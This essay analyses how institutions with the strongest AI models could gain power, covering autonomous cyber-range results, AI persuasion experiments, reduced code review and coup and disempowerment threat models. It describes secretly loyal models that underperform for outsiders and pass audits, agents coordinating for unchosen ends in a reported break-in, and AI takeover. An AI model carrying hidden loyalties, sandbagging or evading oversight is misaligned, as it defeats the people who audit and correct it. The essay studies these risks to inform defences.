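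The essay's boldest claim is that a company staffed by copies of a model would have no principal–agent problem among its staff. Copies don't seek promotions or bigger offices, but they pursue the company's aims only if their training has given them those aims, which developers can't yet guarantee. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated for ends that OpenAI had not chosen. Copies would also repeat the same mistake throughout the company, whereas a human company has at least some staff who see things differently.

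The problem between the company and its owners could get worse. In a footnote, the essay warns that the AI systems running the company would know everything about it, while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. If the systems were loyal to one leader, no colleague would be left to object to that leader's orders.

The essay argues that a single automated company probably would not take over the whole economy. It draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies keep staff because finding, hiring and bargaining with somebody new for every task is expensive. Companies grow until organising another task inside costs as much as buying it from someone else, so they should grow if AI makes internal coordination much cheaper. But a very large company can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses in a market correct such errors.

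Another reason for doubt, which the essay doesn't consider, is that AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check that the other side has kept them. Coase's theory then gives no clear prediction, because company size depends on whether these costs fall further than the cost of coordinating work inside the company. The essay puts the chance that it is roughly right at only 25%, and no company has yet tried to run this way.

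AI already helps executives in a more limited way. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who told an interviewer, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues." Such help could make good executives better without changing how their organisation works.

For now, people also have to approve much of what agents do. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents had needed one five-minute approval a day in August 2026, the company would have needed more than 300 people to review them full-time. It could hire those people, but that would bring back the cost of supervision. It could also have AI do the reviewing or let agents act without approval. Either of these would make the company faster but leave fewer people who could notice an improper order and refuse it.

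### Selling the best model or keeping it

A company with the best model can sell access to it, or keep the model to itself and sell only products made with it. If the company keeps the model to itself, competing software companies have to use an older or weaker one.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that whether a company should sell access to its newest model or keep it depends on how close the competition is. A company with a long lead should sell, because it can charge a high price for access. If several companies are level, none of them can charge much for a model, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the compute. A company with a narrow lead will soon have to compete on products anyway, so it might do best to keep its newest model and use the remaining time to build things that its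 rivals can't.

The article cites Claude Code, Claude Design and OpenAI's coding tools as signs that AI companies are already moving into products. It also predicts that established software companies will be weak competitors, because they have old products to maintain and are slow to reorganise.

Keeping a new model unreleased can be profitable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company is four months ahead of its competitors. It can keep its new model to itself and still sell access to the old one.

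| Invented monthly profit during the lead | Sells access to the new model | Keeps the new model |
|---|---|---|
| From selling access to models | $500 million | $200 million |
| From its own products | $300 million | $450 million |
| Total | $800 million | $650 million |

Keeping the model unreleased costs the company $150 million a month, or $600 million over the four months. It then releases the model because its rivals have caught up. Suppose some of the customers it won in the meantime stay and add $50 million a month to its profit. The company breaks even if they stay for a year, gains $600 million overall if they stay for two years, and loses $300 million if they leave after six months.

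Now suppose that competition from close rivals has already cut the profit from selling access, to $300 million a month for the new model and $100 million for the old one. Product profits are the same as before. Keeping the model now costs only $50 million a month, and the company breaks even four months after the lead ends. Big Technology's argument is strongest in this case, because the company gives up little profit by refusing to sell access.

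The result depends on the customers who wanted access, some of whom would move to a rival's model and never come back. If losing them cost the company $30 million a month after the lead ended, it would take 30 months to break even in the first case and 10 in the second. The example also ignores that a short lead gives the company less time to win product customers.

So the argument depends on whether customers stay once rivals have equally good models. *What fully automated firms will look like* gives one reason they might. Once skilled labour is easy to copy, a company's main protection is the data and know-how that its rivals can't get, and a popular product collects more of both. But Zvi's account of Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers leave within months when a competitor's model is better, which would make a brief head start much less valuable.

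Big Technology recognises that withholding models would probably "demolish" the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI earn from selling access, just as they prepare to go public. That revenue also pays for compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of withholding models in an interview that month. He called the concentration of power through AI "a terrifying thing" and said he wanted everybody to have the technology.

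Altman may well mean it, but OpenAI makes its money by selling access, so it has a commercial reason to reassure customers, and his statement does not bind the company. Both companies kept selling new flagship models through November 2026. The closest example of the predicted strategy, though a mild one, is Anthropic's Claude Security product, which lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2. A security company that hasn't passed Anthropic's checks has to compete with this product without being able to use the model behind it. Anthropic says the checks are for safety, but they could also help its sales.

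### Breaking into computer networks

An institution can also use such models to try to hack into computer networks for information or leverage. The best public measurements of how well AI models do this come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, often before their release. It builds simulated company networks, called "ranges", and lets models attack them without human help.

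One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

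AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the same progress by how long an expert would need for the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

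Both of these ranges were badly defended. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, to simulate a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs software on each machine to detect attacks. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts with a network connection but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

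The results came out on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the hardened range, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had done best on The Last Ones in the middle of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, presumably in an unusually fast run.

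AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The results therefore show what someone with unrestricted access could do, such as an employee of the developer or a government agency granted the same access. An ordinary customer of GPT-6.2 Astra would first have to get past its filters.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models appear to be inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI had intended. The network was small and on one site, whereas most companies rely on cloud services.

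Other facts suggest that the test understated the models' abilities. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better tools or a person steering the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

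The low cost of these attacks could matter more to a large institution than the model's skill. Intelligence agencies already employ people who can break into networks like Zero Energy, but too few to attack every network they want to. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, attacking 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000.

Breaking into a network does not by itself give an attacker control over what the network's owner does. The attacker still has to choose a useful target, stay hidden, interpret what it finds and avoid the consequences. A company that broke into a competitor's network would be committing a crime, and any employee who knew could report it. Many governments authorise their own agencies to break into networks abroad, and some do so at home. AISI's results therefore give more reason to worry about what a government could do with an AI company's models than about what the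 company could do alone.

Such an exclusive ability is also most useful while it is secret. Stix and colleagues quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, who changed the outcome of battles with a capability that only a few people understood. An enemy who learns that his codes have been broken can change them. Similarly, a company that learns of the newest models' abilities can follow Haigh's advice to take old systems offline and install security updates within hours.

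The advantage probably wouldn't stay exclusive for long. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that AISI had found open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 separate cyber tasks. At the start of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap seems to be longer for complete attacks. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

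### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a more direct way to get people to do what an institution wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Human persuaders who were ordinary online workers could earn a £10 bonus, and the others competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

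| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | How much further AI moved opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance, and the AI was still about four points ahead.

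The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving them false information.

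In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

These effects had mostly disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

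A small lasting effect could still matter if it reached enough people. If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have one such conversation, and each of them moved by 1.9 points, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, which could decide only a very close vote. Even that assumes ordinary voters, most of whom can close the chat, would behave like paid participants who had agreed to read long messages for a quarter of an hour. Voters may also trust a friend or a doctor more than a stranger, which the experiments didn't test.

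The experiments also used models that the public could already buy, so they can't show whether an internal model would be more persuasive. Its advantage may be small. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a rival campaign can get most of the effect from an ordinary subscription, and could answer each claim with one of its own. Unrestricted access might be a bigger advantage than greater persuasiveness, for instance if public models refused to run deceptive campaigns.

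Hackenburg and colleagues identify a different source of power, which doesn't require a secret model. The company that supplies a model decides which positions it will argue for. Even if every campaign could buy the same model, the supplier could help one side by making the model argue less readily for the other. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company could also reach the same person repeatedly. Nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations make the persuasive effect last. Customers might notice a strong bias and leave, as they could with the instruction in Grok 3's system prompt, but a slight bias on a few subjects would be harder to detect.

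### More output without matching results

The arguments about coordination and markets are based on the assumption that an organisation with better AI will get more done. Software companies have tested this assumption the most, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of proposed code changes per developer by a factor of about 1.8. Human reviewers could not keep up, and the company kept pace mostly by letting changes skip human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

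AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to finish than comparable changes by the same developers, and drew about 9% more comments from human reviewers. They were also larger, with a median of 66 lines instead of 41, but the company accepted them as often as other changes. The number of changes that developers later had to undo rose by a factor of 1.4, less than the rise in total changes, so by that measure quality didn't collapse when people reviewed less of the work.

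The study is therefore evidence against the idea that AI output turns directly into results, but it also shows how a company can get around the bottleneck. The number of code changes is still a poor measure of success. A company can nearly double its changes without gaining customers, because somebody has to decide which features are worth building and people have to want them.

Other companies report the same strain. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers found that AI-assisted changes were more numerous, larger and sometimes worse, and that tired reviewers skimmed or skipped them. Developers said AI reviewers helped with speed and quality, but those who used them found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the most work may have adopted the tools first. At least one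 company, StrongDM, has given up human review altogether and instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

All these companies used models that others could also buy. A stronger internal model might write code that needs less review, or review code better, in which case its developer would gain more than these companies did. But a better model can't make human reviewers read faster. The institution with the strongest models would gain most from them if it required human approval for less of the work, but it would then lose some of its internal checks.

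## How could the advantage become lasting control over others?

A company or government with the best AI models might outdo everyone else at research, hacking and persuasion and still be unable to make judges or soldiers obey it. To control others, it has to overcome or bypass the people who can refuse. Researchers disagree about how that could happen. Their accounts can be compared by who gains power, how they gain it, which check fails and what the end state is.

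The accounts share the idea that anyone who wants to do something big today needs many other people's work, which limits what a ruler can do, and that AI could end that dependence. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is about a lead over rival projects, because a president could use AI to escape his citizens' control without being ahead of any other country.

### Why rulers have needed other people

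The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the government, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. All of these people can refuse, strike or leak what they know.

A coup can be military, in which officers take over by force or the threat of it, or executive, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted military coup. They have been less secure against their own leaders. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson cited Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian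 by 2020.

A faction with perhaps a tenth of the army can carry out a coup if the other soldiers believe it has already won. Davidson drew on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Governing afterwards takes far more people. In Ghana, officers who had seized power returned it to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was so widespread that the country no longer worked.

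An illegal plan that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the plan, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 participants it is 37%, and with 20 it is 82%. Real people don't decide independently, since fear can silence a whole office and one refusal can encourage others. But a plotter who needs only 20 people instead of 1,000 is still far more likely to keep the plan secret, even if those 20 are no more loyal than the rest.

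Forethought argues that AI labour could reduce the number almost to zero. The argument is about systems much more capable than today's that would surpass top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimated that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of such systems, if each used computation as efficiently as a human brain. For comparison, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work in August 2026.

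### AI that obeys one leader

An AI system could put one leader's orders above the law and everyone else's interests. Forethought calls this "singular loyalty" and treats it as one of three risk factors for a coup, along with hidden loyalties and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Singular loyalty could develop openly, without anyone initially planning a coup. Forethought gives three hypothetical examples. At an AI company, managers reject extra ethical limits on the systems that replace senior engineers, because the limits would slow the work. During an international crisis, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. A popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks, and continues even when officials resign in protest.

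These leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and they have real authority. It is hard to specify what an AI should do when an order may exceed that authority, for instance when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. A government at war might deploy obedient systems before anyone has solved this problem.

Davidson told AXRP that singular loyalty could be enough by itself for a president to take control. If robots loyal only to the president made up much of the army, he would not need brilliant strategic advice from an AI, because his strategy would be obvious. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who tried to take control today would get little help from them. Davidson thinks the framers clearly meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces. But they did not foresee robots, and he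 wasn't confident that the Constitution's text would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president.

Obedient AI systems could weaken the checks on a leader well before they replaced an army's soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor rules strictly against his opponents and leave his supporters alone. Officials who might have delayed such an order, or told a journalist about it, would no longer be involved. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist to restrain the people in office.

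The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the objection that other people would have powerful AI too and could use it to stop the leader. Davidson replied that the leader's advantage in this case is his authority. An opposition party with an equally good model can ask it for analysis and advice, but cannot install it on the army's robots or give it the legal powers of a ministry.

That reply is good for a government that has already automated its army and offices, but weaker for the years before, when legislators and courts could still block the purchases. The people AI is about to replace would also see it coming, and could object while the government still needed them. Resigning, as the officials do in Forethought's example, might be the least effective way to object, because it creates the vacancies that the president wants to fill with AI.

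### Hidden loyalties

An AI system might also appear to serve its owner or the public while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit would be an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state. Since AI companies use their models to build the next ones, a loyalty hidden in an internal model could pass to its successors and eventually to systems that a government or army buys, even if the buyer tests them carefully.

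In April 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to give a model a hidden loyalty of this kind without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The danger would increase as AI took over building AI, because fewer people would see how a model was made. One early sign of that trend is the software company that let changes skip human review to keep up with its AI-written code. Neither that company nor any AI developer is known to have built a model with such a loyalty.

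For now, employees are a strong safeguard. Davidson agreed with Filan that if a company asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would backfire. He worries about a later stage, when a chief executive could give the work to AI instead of asking staff.

Filan also doubted that an executive would dare to rely on such a model. Anyone who builds a secretly loyal AI has shown that an AI can hide its loyalties, and should worry that it is deceiving them too. Heads of AI companies have comfortable lives, so even a 1 in 20 chance of helping a hostile AI take over should deter them.

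Davidson replied that a model can be capable of deceiving its makers without tending to do so, and that the company might have better tests for that tendency than outsiders do. He also expects that companies will be able to train a hidden loyalty into a model on purpose before models can deceive their makers on their own initiative. He added that an executive who is already willing to sell a model widely has accepted some risk that it is misaligned, meaning it has aims its makers didn't intend.

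But Davidson conceded part of the objection. Someone planning a coup would have to spread the model faster and further than they otherwise would, and fear that it was misaligned would be a reason not to. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should make this fear more credible.

However, the public can't rely on misalignment for protection. As Forethought points out, a leader who wrongly believed that his AI was loyal to him might stage a successful coup and then lose power to the AI. Citizens would lose control whether the leader or the AI ended up in power.

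A company trying to plant hidden loyalties in military AI would also face practical obstacles. Davidson told AXRP that an army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, which a company's general-purpose model would not control directly. Contractors would review the designs, and military security staff already look for foreign interference. Researchers might also discover a hidden loyalty years later by testing an old model with better methods. A president does not face this risk, because he can openly demand obedient systems.

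### Exclusive access to the best models

Of the risk factors, exclusive access involves internal models most directly. Forethought expects it to grow in two ways. The number of leading AI projects could shrink because of rising costs, a runaway lead in AI research, or a government decision to merge them. Within each project, access could also narrow to a few people. Executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of a model, arguing that it makes them more productive, and heads of state could demand it for national security. Researchers would lose their access if AI replaced them.

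Exclusive access to the best AI makes it easier for a leader to get AI systems that are loyal only to him. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to win the political argument for putting obedient systems into the army, and whether those systems would in fact obey him. His opponents would have to rely on worse advice when they responded.

The advantage also makes hidden loyalties in models harder to find. An auditor's ability to detect one depends partly on how its tools compare with those of the company that built the model. If the company's internal models are far better at AI research than anything the auditor can use, a model could pass an honest and careful audit and still have a hidden loyalty.

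Hidden loyalties could in turn create exclusive access. A secretly loyal model could do its best work for one person and deliberately perform worse for everyone else. Even if the company sold the model publicly, outsiders would lack access to its full abilities and have no reason to suspect it.

Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. The obvious way to use it would be to put loyal AI systems in the army and the government. Without that step, the argument depends on what he called "sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence, such as a small group quickly inventing and manufacturing weapons that no army could resist.

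The main objection to this part of the argument is that AI companies compete with each other. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the strongest capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. When Forethought published its report, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The three were still close together in November 2026, so the predicted drop in the number of leading companies hasn't happened yet, at least among public models. Davidson thinks even two separate developers would provide much of the protection against a takeover, because each could use its own models to check the other's for hidden loyalties.

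Forethought replies that executives or officials could use their positions to seize power even if several companies were equally capable. This argument is stronger for officials than for executives. An executive controls only one company, and rivals have strong reasons to expose him, but a government can give every company in its territory orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

AI companies also have no soldiers and don't make their most advanced chips, and the police can enter their data centres. Weapons manufacturers have long been in a similar position. They build machines that could be used to overthrow a government, yet Davidson knew of no case in which a manufacturer had tried. He argued that this was because manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and because armies buy from several suppliers, which would all have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons could remove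 the need for soldiers, he argued, and a single dominant AI developer might end up providing the AI in every supplier's systems.

Forethought also describes a company that stays so far ahead that it builds its own factories and robots, and turns them against the government when it tries to break the company up. The government would have to wait until the company was strong enough to resist, and the company would probably need a lead of years. Leads among the top American developers have lasted weeks or months. These conditions seem a strong reason to doubt that a company could take control alone. They do little to rule out a coup by a head of state, who already commands soldiers and could take over the companies' chips.

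Davidson compared the two routes and saw arguments on both sides. An AI company has exclusive access to its models by default, while a head of state would have to interfere heavily in their development to get the same access. But the company would have to hide what it was doing. On the evidence of 2026, the greater danger seems to come from a government that uses the companies' models, or from executives and officials working together.

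### Control without a coup

A small group could also gain control gradually while elections, courts and newspapers carried on. *Extreme power concentration* (April 2025, updated December 2025), Hadshar's article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this could happen.

Large projects have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to persuade their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Hadshar argues that AI would free them from having to do this, and that the people with the best models would benefit most.

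She groups the routes to extreme concentration of power under three headings. Power grabs cover the coups that Forethought describes. Economic forces could make a company or country rich enough to buy influence or ignore existing institutions. "Epistemic interference" is her term for anything that stops ordinary people from understanding what is happening and acting together. Each makes the others easier, and the experts she consulted disagreed about which matters most.

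Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex, which in 2029 builds an AI that can do AI research as well as people. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers.

In this scenario, AI companies pay most of the country's taxes by 2032. The president tries to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, but the council's models predict economic collapse and he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it is in the national interest. By 2035, the executives could seize power if they wanted to, but they no longer need to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a similar future in which voters elect whoever offers them the most money, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

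The persuasion experiments of 2026 lend some support to part of this scenario. But the effects on people's opinions had largely worn off after some months, and Apex needs the public to stay persuaded for years. Its plan also depends on no independent developer offering citizens an assistant that gives a different answer. Hadshar lists developments that could spread power more widely. The feedback from AI to AI research might fade, competition might keep giving consumers better models, and AI might make direct democracy more practical.

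*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the resource curse, the tendency of governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Such governments can fund themselves without a healthy and educated population. Drago and Laine argue that AI could have the same effect on any government or company that earns its money from AI instead of from people's work.

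Suppose a government that cares only about revenue is considering whether to spend $1 billion on schools. If better schooling raises workers' later output by $5 billion and the government collects 30% of that in taxes, it gets $1.5 billion back. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises output by only $1 billion, the government gets back $300 million and would do better to spend the money on data centres.

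Real governments also care about votes, which is why those in rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Norway became rich from oil and remained a well-run democracy, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong institutions it had before it found oil. Their explanation implies that a country has to secure its institutions before AI replaces most of its workers.

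Votes restrain a government only if it has to respect the result. If a leader refuses to leave after losing an election, officials, soldiers and ordinary workers have to enforce the result by refusing to cooperate with him. A government that no longer needs any of them can ignore the result more safely. A country might therefore withstand either the intelligence curse or the singular loyalty that Forethought describes for a long time, but the intelligence curse would be most dangerous when the two are combined.

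*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the broadest of these accounts, and it doesn't require anyone to want power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, culture needs human authors and audiences, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence they had simply because they were needed.

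When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others. Companies that employ few people can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can change what voters want. Executives and politicians may also lose control, because those who insist on making decisions personally could fall behind competitors who leave them to AI. Having every AI system obey its owner wouldn't help much, because owners would still be under pressure to delegate more.

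People may be able to notice a slow change and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might take an agreement among many companies or countries, because one that stopped delegating to AI would be at a disadvantage against those that continued. Such an agreement would be difficult to reach, but countries have overcome similar difficulties with labour laws and environmental rules. Voters and workers would also keep much of their bargaining power in the early stages, when the agreement would have to be made.

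Governments could use any of these routes, and authoritarian ones would start with fewer obstacles. Davidson told AXRP that he thinks countries such as China and Russia are at very large risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, though a coup there might only entrench the existing system.

A government could also use its country's AI to dominate other countries. Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would do this as fully as it could, because many influential Americans favour trade and alliances, and because American companies would compete to sell AI abroad. An American dictator could force all of those companies to charge foreigners as much as possible.

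| Account | Who gains power | Route | Check that fails | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought) | AI executives, heads of state or military officials | A small group takes over a state with the help of loyal AI or exclusive access | Soldiers, officials and employees who can refuse | One person or a small group rules, perhaps indefinitely |
| *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar) | A few people in AI companies or governments | Power grabs, great wealth and control of information, probably in combination | Institutions that assume people do the work, and an informed public | A handful of people make every important decision, perhaps with elections continuing |
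| *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine) | Governments and companies that earn their income from AI | Income from AI replaces income from people's work | The economic need for healthy, educated and contented citizens | Rulers can afford to neglect most people |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | Possibly nobody | Competition rewards those who hand work and decisions to AI | The need for human labour, custom and consent | People can no longer steer the economy, culture or the state |

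### Would such control last?

Forethought argues that a ruler who came to power with AI could be unusually hard to remove. An ordinary dictator has to keep his generals and officials content, but this ruler could replace even his closest allies. Strikes would no longer hurt him, and he could instruct AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future.

How long a ruler who used AI to hold power could keep it would depend on which threats remained. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance of lasting 50 years would rise to 78%, but the chance of lasting 200 years would still be only 37%. For control to be close to permanent, AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including succession disputes, foreign enemies and faults in the AI itself.

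*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with every realistic way of regaining it. Handing decisions to AI does not establish this, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the arrangement. The paper holds that each step towards catastrophe needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others.

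The same reasoning applies to concentrated power. A company could own the best models for years, or a government could use them to harass its opponents, and the public might still recover through elections, lawsuits or a change of leader. Ghana's officers lost power because the country couldn't function without other people's cooperation. Anyone who claims AI would make such a regime permanent has to explain why people could no longer end it by withholding cooperation or by any other means.

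### How likely do experts think it is?

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, but he didn't specify a period. He called the number "very made up" and said it was about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself.

Davidson considered some of the necessary conditions likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. He was less sure that a powerful person would decide to do something outrageous, or that the plan would work. If each of those two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, and the remaining conditions lower it further. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a government. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a combined chance of 19%.

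A survey of AI experts produced a similar number for a very different question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be by 2030. The survey took place between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

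Experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation at 18.0% on average (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if companies and governments continued as they were. With practical and cost-effective countermeasures, the average fell to 11%. Power centralisation was among the three most concerning risks for 23.5% of the experts. Only AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

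The 18% estimate covers more than dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation broadly, as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and thereby increasing inequality. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved a worldwide collapse of democracy, but also if it cost more than $100 billion. A few dominant companies that overcharged customers by a combined $20 billion a year would pass that threshold in just over five years, even without weakening democracy.

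The experts may also have been more worried than others in their field. Some had put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, even with countermeasures. This suggests that its estimates are too high overall, so the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

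Countermeasures made less difference to power centralisation than to some other risks. They reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half for reckless competition between AI developers, from about 17% to 7%, but by only about two-fifths for power centralisation. One expert said that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

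The panel agreed that ordinary AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. For nearly all the risks, it assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other regulators. Preventing power centralisation would therefore depend heavily on the institutions most likely to gain power from it.

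## Is it safer to share the strongest models or to hold them closely?

Letting everyone use the best AI models would prevent a few institutions from having exclusive access, but a model that helps a small company compete with a large one may also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Restricting access to keep such a model from criminals leaves the developer, and anyone it chooses to favour, with an advantage over everyone else.

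Sharing also removes only the power that comes from having a better model. A president whose army uses robots that obey only him still controls that army even if every citizen can use the same model.

### Which abilities are dangerous to share?

The case for wide release is strongest when people can quickly protect themselves with the same ability that threatens them. A political campaign that faces a very persuasive chatbot can answer with one of its own, so voters are probably safer if every party has one than if only the government does.

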